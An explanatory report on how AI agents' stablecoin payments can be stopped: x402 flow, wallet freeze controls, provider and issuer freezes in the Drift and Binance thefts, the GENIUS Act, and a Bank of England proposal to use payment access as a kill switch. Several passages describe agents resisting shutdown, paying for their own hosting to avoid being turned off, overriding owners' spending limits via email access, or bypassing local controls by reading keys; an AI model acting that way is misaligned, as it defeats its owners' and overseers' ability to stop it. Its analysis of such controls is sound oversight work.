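JPMorgan's block does not stop an agent from paying in stablecoins, because no card-issuing bank has to approve the payment. The agent's wallet provider has the most similar power. It can refuse to sign a payment, and it may also give the user a button that freezes the agent's spending. The provider or user has to act before the wallet signs an x402 payment, because neither can recall it afterward.

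### An x402 payment, message by message

Suppose a landlord uses an agent to check people who apply for an apartment. The agent wants a $2 background report on one applicant, Maria Garcia, from a website that charges through x402. x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, describes the exchange in detail. In short:

1. The agent requests the report's web address.
2. The seller's server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", and its price and payment options.
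3. The agent picks an option. Its wallet signs a payment of $2, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment or asks a facilitator to do so. If the payment is valid, the server prepares the report.
5. The server settles the payment on the blockchain, either directly or through the facilitator.
6. The server delivers the report with a receipt. If the payment failed to settle, it sends an error instead.

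The seller therefore does the work before the money arrives and gives the agent the report only afterward. The seller and the agent lose their chance to stop the payment at different points.

| Party | Last moment to stop the $2 payment |
|---|---|
| User and wallet provider | Before the wallet signs |
| Company running the agent | Before the agent sends the signed payment |
| Seller | Before its server submits the payment or passes it to the facilitator for settlement |
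| Facilitator | Before it submits the payment to the blockchain |
| Stablecoin issuer | Before the token's contract moves the balance |

The landlord could still make a signed payment fail by emptying the wallet before step 5, but a person would have to act very quickly. The facilitator has only a weak veto, because it never holds the money and the seller can use another facilitator or settle the payment itself.

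Freezing a wallet late usually loses little money. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, a guide from a company that sells wallet technology, explains that each signature covers one transfer of an exact amount and creates no lasting approval. If the landlord freezes the wallet just after it signs a $2 payment, that payment may still go through.

Other ways of charging leave more money exposed. Coinbase, the crypto exchange behind x402, also lets sellers ask the buyer to sign for a maximum amount and then collect only for what the buyer used, or settle many payments later in a batch. Circle also batches very small payments. The agent signs each one, and Circle settles the net amounts in bulk. The longer the gap between signing and settlement, the more signed payments can be outstanding when the user tries to halt payments.

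### Stop controls in three agent wallets

Cobo, a crypto wallet provider, has the simplest controls. Before starting a task, the agent proposes a "pact", a set of terms that the owner approves in a phone app. The owner can freeze the agent's access while keeping the pact, or revoke the pact permanently.

Circle's wallet for agents has no single off switch, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC* (2026), a trade guide. The user has to tighten the spending limits, log the agent out and make sure it can't log in again.

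Coinbase's developer platform lets a user grant a "spend permission", which is recorded on the blockchain and allows an agent to draw a set amount of USDC within a set period. Cancelling the permission requires another blockchain operation.

| Control | Who can use it | When it takes effect | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo: freeze | The owner | At the agent's next request | The pact, which the agent can resume using once the owner lifts the freeze |
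| Cobo: revoke | The owner | At the agent's next request | The agent's ability to propose a new pact |
| Circle: tighter limits | Anyone who can log in and read the emailed code | At the next request through Circle | Permissions that other programs already have to draw on the wallet |
| Circle: log out | Anyone at the computer | At once, on that computer | Sessions on other computers, which last seven days |
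| Coinbase: revoke a spend permission | The account holder | When the blockchain operation is complete | The agent's other credentials |

Cobo's freeze is convenient for a landlord who notices odd purchases and wants to review them before deciding what to do. But lifting the freeze restores the old terms without a new approval, so if loose terms caused the trouble, the landlord should revoke the pact and approve a stricter one.

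Circle limits an agent's spending to 100 USDC a month by default, which protects users who never change the settings. If the landlord's agent got stuck buying the same $2 report, it would have to stop after 50 copies. Users can also set their own caps per transaction, day, week and month, and restrict whom the agent can pay.

These limits are awkward to tighten in an emergency because Circle's software rejects a new limit where one already exists. The user must first reset the old limit, which restores the default. If the user had allowed the agent only 20 USDC a month, resetting raises its limit to 100. Stablecoin Insider warns users not to reset limits during an incident. A user with only a global limit can avoid a reset by adding a stricter limit for a particular blockchain, since the stricter of the two applies.

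Circle warns that anyone who can read the user's inbox can use the emailed code to log in to the wallet and change its spending policies. An agent that manages its owner's email, like the OpenClaw agent that deleted more than 200 messages, could therefore undo its owner's attempt to stop it.

Agentic Wallet, one of Coinbase's two main products for agents, can pay through x402 and keeps the keys on Coinbase's own systems. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* promises spending caps per session and per transaction. Coinbase's overview of the wallet also lists automatic screening for risky or sanctioned recipients but mentions no freeze button.

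The other product, Coinbase for Agents, gives an agent a separate portfolio inside the user's account. In August 2026 it could not yet pay through x402. The user sets a maximum per order and per 24 hours, and Coinbase enforces both on its servers, where the agent can't change them. To withdraw access, the user disconnects the agent in the account's security settings. Deleting the agent's Coinbase skill or clearing the chat doesn't withdraw access.

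Some permissions expire on their own. When Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses Coinbase wallets for agent payments, the user lets the agent sign for 7, 30, 60 or 90 days and can revoke this permission earlier, according to AWS. A short period is a useful backup for a user who may not notice a problem, as Nik Pash did not until strangers told him. But it can't replace a freeze, because an agent can spend its whole limit in the first hour.

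### The provider's right to suspend a wallet

The wallet provider can also stop the agent without being asked. Circle's wallet splits its key into two shares, and a payment from it needs both, so either Circle or the user can block it. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, Circle cannot move money without the user's authorization, and it screens every transfer against sanctions before submitting it.

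Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to reject, delay or suspend requests when it considers this appropriate, and to suspend or terminate a user's access at any time, for any reason, with or without notice. Under EU rules on payment cards, by contrast, a bank needs a justified reason to block a card and must normally explain it.

The terms also state that Circle's measures for complying with sanctions and other laws cannot freeze assets in the wallet. This is technically correct, because the tokens remain at the user's address. But if Circle withholds its share of the key, the landlord may be unable to move the tokens, which could have the same effect as a freeze. The suspension clause includes no right to withdraw them first.

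A user who objects can't appeal to an independent reviewer inside the company. The terms require a written notice and up to 60 days of negotiation before either side can start arbitration. Users can also go to small-claims court, or opt out of arbitration within 30 days of first being offered the choice. Circle accepts no liability for losses from a suspension and limits its total liability to $250. Arbitration in New York would hardly be worth the filing fee for a landlord with $100 in the wallet.

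A user who challenges a suspension also gives up some privacy. The notice must include the user's name, email address and wallet address, and enough detail to evaluate the claim. A user can create the wallet with just an email address, so the notice may link their name to the payments on the public ledger for the first time.

Coinbase's *User Agreement* likewise allows the company to suspend an account, or the sending of assets from it, at its "sole discretion". The clause covers Coinbase for Agents, which runs inside an ordinary Coinbase account. It was still in the agreement on October 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Coinbase User Agreement*, a page that tracks the agreement. Coinbase's (2024) terms for developer tools let it suspend or discontinue a tool at any time without notice. Under the same terms, customers keep control of their digital assets, but that control is less useful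 to a customer who relies on the suspended tool to move them.

Circle has few duties to go with these broad powers. Under its terms, the user is responsible for everything the agent does, and Circle has no obligation to detect repeated requests or abnormal behavior, so a landlord can't count on it to notice a runaway agent. Circle doesn't distinguish payments by people from payments by agents, and can't tell whether the user authorized a request that carries valid credentials.

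A provider with no duty to investigate, on the other hand, can operate with little information. To enforce its limits, Circle needs only the information that other caps require, plus the recipient's address if the user restricts whom the agent can pay. Circle doesn't have to know that the landlord is checking tenants, or which ones.

### Personal data in the payment message

The seller and the facilitator may learn this anyway from the plain text in an x402 payment. In the landlord's purchase, the web address might end in "maria-garcia", the description might be "Background report for Maria Garcia", and the reason might name the apartment. Garcia has no say in this and probably doesn't know a facilitator exists.

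In *Hardening x402*, published in April 2026, Vladimir Stantchev examines how such details leak and tests a filter meant to prevent this. His threat model treats the seller's server as untrusted and assumes that someone may intercept messages in transit. A server might ask the agent to include the user's email address in the payment, and an agent with no rule against it would comply. The server might also request too large a payment, or someone might submit a signed payment twice. The model does not cover theft of the wallet's key.

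Stantchev argues that a facilitator handling personal data on someone's behalf needs a data-processing agreement under European law, and that most x402 deployments have none. Monitoring payments afterward doesn't solve the problem, because the personal details have already been sent. His software therefore works on the user's side, after the server quotes its price and before the wallet signs the payment. It replaces any personal details it finds with labels such as "PERSON", checks the amount against the user's spending limits, blocks duplicates and records what it did. If the software crashes, the payment doesn't go out.

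To test the filter, Stantchev generated 2,000 sets of the three text fields and planted 875 personal details in them. He tried 42 configurations. The one he recommends combines fixed patterns with a language-processing model that recognizes names. Precision is the share of its detections that were correct, and recall is the share of planted details that it found. The score $F_1$ combines the two:

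$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.972 \times 0.834}{0.972 + 0.834} \approx 0.898$$

| Detail | Number planted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 313 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bank account, Social Security and card numbers | 209 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Phone numbers | 32 | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Names | 321 | 0.894 | 0.551 |
| All details | 875 | 0.972 | 0.834 |

The filter is fast enough for routine use. It took no more than 5.73 milliseconds in 99% of timed calls, well below Stantchev's 50-millisecond limit. Matching fixed patterns alone took at most 0.02 milliseconds in 99% of calls but found no names.

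The recall figures imply that the filter missed 145 details, 144 of them names. The model relies on capital letters and surrounding words, so it would probably catch the name in "Background report for Maria Garcia" but miss "maria-garcia" in the web address. Stantchev suggests splitting web addresses at hyphens and other separators before looking for names.

The results may not carry over to real payments. Stantchev wrote the examples in English from templates, and he assumed, based on an estimate, that 36% of payments contain personal data. He also didn't test servers that disguise the data they request, although his threat model includes dishonest servers.

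The filter also can't hide the web address from the seller, because the agent sends it in step 1, before the filter starts. Removing the address from the payment can at most hide it from the facilitator. Even that could fail, because the server sends the facilitator its own payment details, which the filter can't edit.

Still, this is a rare privacy measure that doesn't interfere with a freeze. Cobo needs to know which agent to block, Circle needs the amount and recipient, and the stablecoin's issuer needs the address that holds it. None of them needs Garcia's name, which the filter removes before the wallet signs, while keeping the details a freeze depends on. A provider investigating a suspicious payment would have less text to go on, but the landlord could show it the agent's own records if necessary.

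### Automation without independence

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey first published in June, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and *execution autonomy* if it keeps running when people try to tamper with it or shut it down. The survey lists among the field's misconceptions the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn and spend by itself. Companies that sell agent wallets often make this claim.

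Holding USDC doesn't make the landlord's agent smarter, and whoever runs its model or server can still turn it off. The wallet only lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation. Ordinary financial systems can offer that too. According to the survey, however, blockchain payments are harder to censor, which matters to users who expect someone to block their payments.

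The argument is convincing for agents that run on an AI platform or the user's own computer. It is less reassuring about losses, because someone has to notice the problem before turning the agent off. Pash, for example, could have shut down Lobstar Wilde at any time. Turning off an agent also doesn't stop a thief who has copied its credentials, whereas freezing the wallet would stop both the agent and the thief.

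The claim is weaker for an agent that can pay for its own computing. If it could move between hosts that no single company controls, there might be no obvious server to shut down. A wallet alone wouldn't make such an agent independent, but it would be hard for the agent to keep paying for hosting without one. The survey warns that combining AI with decentralized systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) also warns that blockchains may make it very difficult to stop an agent from pursuing harmful ends.

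### A wallet that no provider can freeze

If the user holds the entire key, no wallet provider can freeze the wallet or suspend its owner. Circle's tool for agent wallets also supports these self-held wallets. According to Stablecoin Insider, the self-held wallets bypass Circle's spending policies, sanctions screening and audit log.

The landlord would then have to do the provider's job. Software such as Stantchev's can enforce a spending limit on the landlord's computer, but an agent that can read the key could bypass the software and sign payments itself. Turning off the agent may not be enough, because a copy of the key could exist elsewhere and nobody can cancel a key the way Cobo cancels a pact. Stablecoin Insider advises treating any key the agent has held as still active until the owner empties the address and stops using it.

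Circle, the issuer of USDC, can block an address even when the wallet is self-held. The block would stop the agent and a thief from moving the USDC, but it would also stop the landlord from moving it to safety.

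## Circle and Tether: the stablecoin issuer's freeze, from Drift to Binance

Agents that pay through x402 commonly use USDC, so its issuer, Circle, can halt payments by an agent whose user has never dealt with the company. Circle's *USDC Terms* apply to everyone who holds the token, including people without a Circle account, who don't count as customers. Switching to USDT wouldn't help, because Tether has much the same power over its own token. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) puts the two companies' share of all stablecoins in circulation at 86%.

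The best evidence of how issuers use this power comes from two large thefts in 2026. Neither began with an agent's purchase, but an issuer would use the same function to freeze an agent's address.

### The blacklist in the token's code

According to Circle's documentation, the company holds all seven roles that control the USDC contract on each blockchain. One of them, the blacklister, can block all transfers to and from an address by adding it to a blacklist, and can also remove it.

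Suppose a bakery's agent sells cakes and buys flour from one address holding 3,000 USDC. If Circle blacklists the address, the agent can't pay the mill and customers can't pay the agent. The blacklist also stops payments that the agent has signed but the facilitator hasn't yet submitted, which a wallet provider's freeze would let through. According to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026), Tether's blacklist stops an address from sending USDT. If Tether blacklisted the bakery's address, customers could therefore keep paying it in USDT, but the agent couldn't spend it.

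Circle can also pause the whole USDC contract on a blockchain, which halts every USDC transfer there. It reserves this for a serious bug or a compromised key. A pause would stop a runaway agent's USDC payments on that blockchain, but also everyone else's.

A blacklist doesn't affect other coins at the same address, so the bakery could still spend its ether. A thief can also avoid the blacklist by swapping USDC for ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer. Some of the money stolen from the exchange Bitget in September 2026 had already been swapped this way, so the issuers couldn't freeze it.

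Until last fall, Circle used its blacklist much less than Tether did. By August 2026 it had frozen roughly $109 million at about 372 addresses, according to Stablecoin Insider, while Tether had frozen more than $4.2 billion at over 7,200.

### Drift: six hours without a freeze

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, in 12 minutes. Gizmodo reports that they had allegedly prepared for six months as part of a North Korean intelligence operation. After the theft, they moved about $232 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer service.

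Moving the money took far longer than stealing it. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* describes more than 100 transactions over roughly six hours. If the $232 million moved at a steady pace, a freeze after 40 minutes would have stopped about $200 million of it.

Circle did not block the thieves' addresses. In a post nine days later, *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), the company said it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, put it slightly differently at a press conference in Seoul, saying the company could freeze a wallet at the direction of law enforcement or the courts. The difference matters because the police can ask for a freeze within minutes, while a court order may take days. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported that New York prosecutors had complained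 to US senators in January about Circle refusing police requests that came without a court order.

Tether had no part in the decision but helped cover the resulting losses. Fortune (2026) reported that it put up $127.5 million in loans and grants for Drift, less than half of what the exchange had lost.

### Binance: $1.8 billion in 40 minutes

On October 29, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. They emptied wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). US investigators again blame North Korea. During months of preparation, the attackers had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools.

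Binance couldn't stop the theft by suspending withdrawals. Ethereum lets an account delegate control to a program, and the attackers had set up such delegations in advance. These kept working until Binance revoked them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026). A user who freezes an agent's wallet but forgets to revoke a spend permission on the blockchain could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

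This time both issuers acted quickly, at the request of Binance and the US government. Weeks and Kharif report that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes and that Circle froze $1.1 billion. According to TRM Labs, a blockchain-tracing firm cited by Novaknown, Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later. The higher totals may include later freezes, and the times may be counted from different moments.

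| Who froze | What | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | USDT | $1.57 billion |
| Circle | USDC | $1.1 billion |
| Ripple | RLUSD, its stablecoin | $40 million |
| World Liberty Financial | USD1, its stablecoin, and WLFI tokens | $29 million |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,425 ETH | $19 million |

The council also froze 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. Circle's share alone was about ten times everything it had frozen by August.

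The thieves kept more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 BTC, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) covers an interview in which Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said recovery depends on investigators finding the money at exchanges in time.

### The Abu Dhabi order and the US forfeiture claim

The freezes kept the money from the thieves but didn't return it to Binance. Some issuers and exchanges need a formal court order before they can release frozen funds, so Binance went to the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial center. Halvorsen (2026), in *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain*, reported that Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order, which it announced on November 18. The order covers up to $6.5 billion. By the date of the announcement, companies had frozen or intercepted about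 $2.85 billion, or 45% of what was stolen.

Because nobody has identified the thieves, Binance's lawyers send the legal notices to blockchain addresses. They keep a list of about 26,000 addresses that hold stolen assets and add to it as the money moves. Exchanges and issuers can see each new address and freeze what arrives there. The court also ordered that stolen assets be delivered to Binance, including those frozen by companies that were not accused of any wrongdoing.

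U.S. prosecutors want the government to become the legal owner of the frozen USDC. On November 23 they filed a claim in Washington for about $1.17 billion, held at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, according to Thompson (2026), in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*. Circle has agreed to create replacement tokens if they win, but Binance would get the money only if the government passed it on. As of November 24, the court had not ruled, according to Stone (2026), in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers*.

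The official totals may overstate how far the recovery has progressed. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) credits the government with helping to freeze, seize "and/or" return over $2.9 billion, without giving a separate figure for each. Circle had already frozen the $1.17 billion, so it is not an additional recovery. Binance has covered its customers' losses with its own money, so the company, rather than its customers, is waiting for the funds.

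### Frozen holders who stole nothing

Daodu says some of the wallets frozen after the Binance theft did not belong to the thieves, and warns that holders can receive stolen coins in an ordinary trade between two people. It isn't clear how many such holders there were.

A better-documented case came a week before the Drift theft. On March 23, Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to exchanges, casinos and currency-trading services because of a sealed civil case in the United States. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT said the businesses did not appear to be connected. After public criticism, Circle unfroze one of the wallets, belonging to the company Goated.com, within days (Francis, *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash*).

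Agents could make such cases more common, because an agent that sells things may accept money from anyone. Suppose a thief orders a $40 cake from the bakery's agent with stolen USDC. If investigators trace the payment and put the bakery's address on their list, the issuer might block all 3,000 USDC. The agent could check the blacklist before accepting a payment, but it would miss any address that Circle hasn't blocked yet. Keeping only a small balance at the address that receives customers' payments would limit the damage.

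The bakery might not be able to get the block lifted by explaining itself to Circle. If Circle imposed the block under a legal order, its policy allows a reversal once the court or authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies. The bakery would have to persuade a court, possibly in another country, and might not be allowed to read the case if it is sealed. Some Tether customers told Weeks and Kharif that they had to pay a fee to get their money back.

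When an agent platform pools many users' money at one address, a single block on that address can freeze all of their funds. In its policy, Circle reserves the right to object to an order to block a pooled address if the block would threaten the stablecoin, but it doesn't commit to objecting.

### Speed against a court order

Supporters of fast freezes can point to the money Circle's caution may have cost. ZachXBT lists 15 cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million, in which he alleges that Circle did too little. Scott Simons, a police detective in Wisconsin, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle refused a request or the court order arrived too late. An issuer can also lift a mistaken freeze but can't reverse a theft, so if it corrects its mistakes quickly, the bakery loses a day's business, while a victim of theft may lose everything.

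Allaire replied in April that a private company would face a "moral quandary" if it decided such cases itself, according to Stocktwits' *Circle CEO Warns Of ‘Moral Quandary’ In Companies Freezing Crypto Assets*. Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued that if issuers froze more than the law requires, law would become "what a single executive inside a single corporation decides." The issuer would be judging cases in its own system while also having commercial interests.

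This objection is particularly strong for agents. On the ledger, a theft can look the same as a purchase the user regrets, so an issuer would have to rely on what someone told it. A rival bakery could falsely report the agent's address as stolen and stop the agent from doing business for a weekend. A judge might also be misled, but would at least require evidence under penalty of perjury.

Neither method has proved reliable, though. The freeze on the 16 business wallets was apparently overbroad, even though it was connected to a court case. The Binance freeze came within an hour and seems to have mostly hit the right target, but it was an unusually easy case because the victim was well known, the sum was enormous and the US government backed the request. A dispute over an agent's $200 payment would have none of these advantages.

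To make the legal process faster, the investor Nic Carter suggested a specialized court that could "move at the speed of the internet", as quoted in Blockport's *Circle will not freeze USDC without court order*. Circle wants a safe harbor, a rule that would protect issuers from liability when they act quickly against crime. But an issuer protected from lawsuits might have less reason to be careful. A safe harbor that covered only a freeze of a few days, unless a court extended it, would keep most of the benefit and limit the harm from a mistake.

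### What Circle's terms allow

Circle's public statements suggest that it has little discretion, but its own documents give it a good deal.

| Document | When Circle may block an address |
|---|---|
| Post after Drift, April 2026 | When an appropriate authority legally compels it |
| Access-denial policy | When a law or legal order requires it, or when Circle decides that not blocking would threaten the stablecoin network |
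| USDC terms | When Circle decides, "in its sole discretion", that the address may be associated with illegal activity or a breach of the terms |

A user who relied on the post would expect a legal order before any freeze, but the terms allow a freeze on suspicion alone. The documents don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can choose not to use a right it reserves.

The ground Circle relied on in October is unclear. A court could hardly have issued an order within 40 minutes of the theft. The network-security ground seems meant for attacks on USDC itself, such as using a stolen key to create tokens, whereas the Binance thieves stole existing ones. Sanctions on North Korea might have justified a block, but they might also have justified one after Drift, once investigators suspected the same country. Circle may have accepted the government's request as sufficient, which would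 fit Allaire's remarks in Seoul better than it would fit the April post.

The bakery can't predict from this how Circle would respond if the police called about the bakery's agent. The response might depend on the size of the case and how much criticism Circle had recently received.

### The GENIUS Act

The United States adopted its first federal stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It requires issuers to have policies to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law, according to a Senate Banking Committee summary. An issuer therefore can't avoid these disputes by building a token without a blacklist. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless the company can and will obey lawful orders.

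The U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a lawful order as a final and valid order under federal law, from a court or an authorized federal agency. It must:

- require someone to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or prevent the transfer of stablecoins they issued
- specify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity"
- be open to review or appeal.

An order to freeze "all AI agents run by company X" would probably be too vague, because the issuer couldn't tell from the ledger which addresses those agents use. An order that listed the addresses would more easily be specific enough. The Binance list is a harder case because, although each of its 26,000 addresses is specific, the list grows after the judge has signed the order. A US court would have to decide whether the order covers addresses added later.

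The definition requires some possibility of review, but it doesn't require that the holder be told of the order before the freeze, and it sets no deadline for a court to consider an appeal. It also doesn't cover freezes that an issuer imposes on its own initiative, so the act would give the bakery more protection against a freeze ordered by a federal court than against one Circle chooses to impose. The act also doesn't change the Treasury's existing power to block transactions in dollar stablecoins.

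### Does the power to freeze create a duty?

Victims have tried to turn the issuer's ability to help into an obligation, with little success so far.

A man in Wisconsin lost about 381,000 USDC to someone who pretended to be in a relationship with him. A county court ordered Circle to freeze the tokens in August 2025, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered it to invalidate the tokens and send the same amount of new ones to the sheriff. Circle answered that it couldn't, and state prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor for disobeying the court, ICIJ reported. Circle called the complaint meritless. It argued that it had no technical ability to carry out the order, that the court lacked jurisdiction, and that prosecutors had ignored its offers to find another way to compensate the victim.

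The code supports Circle's technical argument only in part. According to its documentation, only an authorized company that owns tokens can destroy them, so Circle can't burn tokens at a thief's address. But Circle can upgrade the contract, and Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces stolen crypto, told ICIJ that it could simply add the missing function. Tether already has one and says it has reissued $1.1 billion in illicitly obtained tokens. Circle could also leave the old tokens frozen forever and issue new ones, as it has agreed to do for the Binance money. Since the GENIUS Act's definition includes orders to burn tokens, Circle's argument that it can't do so may become weaker in federal court. Circle might still be able to use it against a state court, whose warrant isn't an order under federal law.

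New York's prosecutors suspect a financial motive, because Circle earns interest on the dollars that back frozen tokens. At an illustrative interest rate of 4%, the man's $381,000 would earn about $15,000 a year and the frozen Binance money about $44 million. The $15,000 hardly seems worth risking a criminal charge, so Circle's caution in small cases more likely comes from fear of being sued for destroying the wrong person's tokens.

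The CelaCare case involved a mistake rather than a crime, so it is closer to what an agent might do. An executive at the medical technology company typed an 8 instead of a B and sent $1 million in USDC to an address that had never made a transaction. CelaCare asked Circle to block the address so that nobody could ever spend the money, and Circle declined. *Court says Circle owes nothing for $1m of USDC* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of CelaCare's lawsuit on December 7, 2026.

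CelaCare relied on a Delaware rule that makes a company replace a lost share certificate. The court held that the rule covers paper certificates and didn't apply because CelaCare had sent away the asset itself. The claim that Circle had unfairly profited also failed, because CelaCare had bought its tokens from Coinbase and couldn't show that Circle had received CelaCare's money. Two consumer organizations, Americans for Financial Reform and Consumer Federation of America (2025), had filed a brief supporting CelaCare.

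The court did not rule that issuers never owe anything, that misdirected stablecoins are generally unrecoverable, or that Circle was unable to block the address. A customer who could trace newly issued tokens back to Circle might do better. Still, a user whose agent garbles an address shouldn't count on the issuer, and the mistake is easy to make. In a case described by the Delaware Courts, 511,435 USDC went astray because of a "D" in place of a "b". A wallet that lets the agent pay only approved addresses would prevent this kind of loss with almost no downside.

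People who lost money in the Drift theft have filed a class action accusing Circle of failing to act as the thieves moved their money. Circle asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case, arguing that inaction isn't enough to make it liable, according to Price (2026) in *Circle Says It's Not Liable To Crypto Users For Drift Hack*. In *McCollum v. Circle Internet Group Inc* (2026), which lists the case as pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Circle, arguing that a financial company shouldn't be liable for aiding a crime merely because it stayed neutral while criminals misused its services.

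If the Drift victims won, issuers would have a strong reason to freeze first and investigate later. A missed theft could then cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, while a bakery whose funds were wrongly frozen might have a claim for a few thousand. A duty to act would need a matching penalty for careless freezes, or the faster freezes would harm uninvolved holders.

### How investigators follow the money

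Because the ledger is public, an issuer can decide what to freeze without asking the user for information. Firms such as TRM Labs and Elliptic are paid to read the ledger, whereas an investigator who wants a bank's records normally needs the bank's help or a legal order.

An investigator starts from an address with a known history, such as one that received money from Binance, and follows each transfer to the next address. Software groups addresses that seem to have the same owner, for example because they move money together, and labels the ones that belong to exchanges and other known services. These groupings are educated guesses, so an error can lead the issuer to freeze the wrong person's money.

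The trail consists of addresses until it reaches a company that knows its customers. For the bakery, a name could become attached in several places:

- The exchange that sold the bakery its first USDC probably checked the owner's identity.
- The agent's wallet provider may have an email address.
- The mill knows where it delivers the flour.
- Circle requires an identity check from anyone who wants to redeem USDC for dollars directly.

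Any one of these matches exposes all the other payments from the same address. A separate address for each supplier would help, but transfers between the bakery's own addresses could still connect them.

The freeze is also public, unlike a bank's freeze on an account. Anyone can check whether an address is on the USDC contract's blacklist, as Stablecoin Insider explains, so a supplier could find out about the bakery's block before the bakery did. The public can't see the reason for the block, and a customer might assume the worst.

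People who try to avoid this exposure risk looking like criminals. Tornado Cash is a mixer, software that pools deposits from many users so that observers can't easily match them with later withdrawals. When the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, Circle blocked the related addresses, even though the pools held both lawful and unlawful money. In *The Responsibility of Trust* (2022), Circle defended its compliance but called using a blocklist to cut off an entire open-source protocol "flawed", and wrote that privacy should be a design principle for digital dollars. Thieves do use such tools. Thompson reports that Elliptic still found roughly $2.35 billion in Binance money in linked wallets, and that at least $247 million of it had passed through mixers or similar services.

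The issuer needs very little private information to impose a freeze compared with a bank or an AI platform, because the ledger shows the address and often much of the reason. The issuer needs so little only because every user's payments are already exposed. If a stablecoin hid amounts or the links between payments, the issuer would have to get that information another way.

### A freeze by vote

The companies and people that run a blockchain can also act together to freeze money. On May 22, 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but about $162 million stayed on Sui. Sui's validators, which check transactions and add them to the ledger, agreed to ignore any transaction from the thief's two addresses. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with two-thirds of the voting power, so validators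 with a little more than a third can block it by refusing to approve it.

Only the thief had the key, so returning the money also required the validators to vote on an upgrade that would move it without the thief's signature. Validators with about 90.9% of the voting power supported the upgrade, and the money went to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm controlled jointly. The process took about a week from theft to vote, far less than the forfeiture case over the Binance money is likely to take.

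A block of this kind works on coins that have no issuer. After the Binance theft, Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers in a similar way to move stolen assets without the attackers' key, as Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) describes. But the council could act only on its own network, and the 8,425 ETH it froze was about 2% of the ether the thieves still held.

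Sharing the decision makes it harder for one executive to freeze an agent's money on a whim. It also makes small cases impractical, since nobody will call a vote over a purchase as small as the bakery's flour. Unlike a court, the voters have a financial interest in the outcome. Votes on Sui count in proportion to the coins staked with each validator, and those who hold the most coins have the most to lose if a theft damages the blockchain's reputation. The validators needed only the two addresses to block the thief, not identity documents, but the owner of a wrongly accused address would have had no right to a hearing before the vote.

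## Payment access as a lever of government: a proposal for AI agents and Canada's freezes of 2022

A government can order companies to block payments before any theft has occurred. In September 2025, Peter Denton of the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division proposed in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that authorities use access to payments to control AI agents in general. The article appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff can support or challenge prevailing policy. The views on the blog are those of its authors and not necessarily the Bank's.

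Canada used a similar power against people in February 2022, when it had banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Two courts have since ruled on those freezes, and their reasoning helps show what could go wrong with Denton's proposal.

### Denton's proposal

Denton is concerned about agents that pursue long-term goals without asking anyone and that may resist being shut down. Such an agent could run on several cloud services in several countries, so there would be no single machine to unplug. But it would probably need money, which it could use to hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise on social media to influence opinion.

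If agents depend on Visa, Stripe or SWIFT (the network through which banks send each other payment instructions), then withdrawing access to these services could act as a kill switch. The law already makes banks, card networks and exchanges identify their customers, watch for money laundering and block people under sanctions. Denton would adapt these duties to agents and lists five possible rules:

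- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach payment services
- caps on agents' spending, or limits on its purpose
- procedures for flagging and escalating unusual payments by agents
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

The new rules would apply only to agents, so people would keep the financial freedom they have now. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling means making an existing AI model more capable, for instance by giving it tools. Payment access is one such tool, and a government could take it away. The government could also relax the rules if the fears about agents proved exaggerated.

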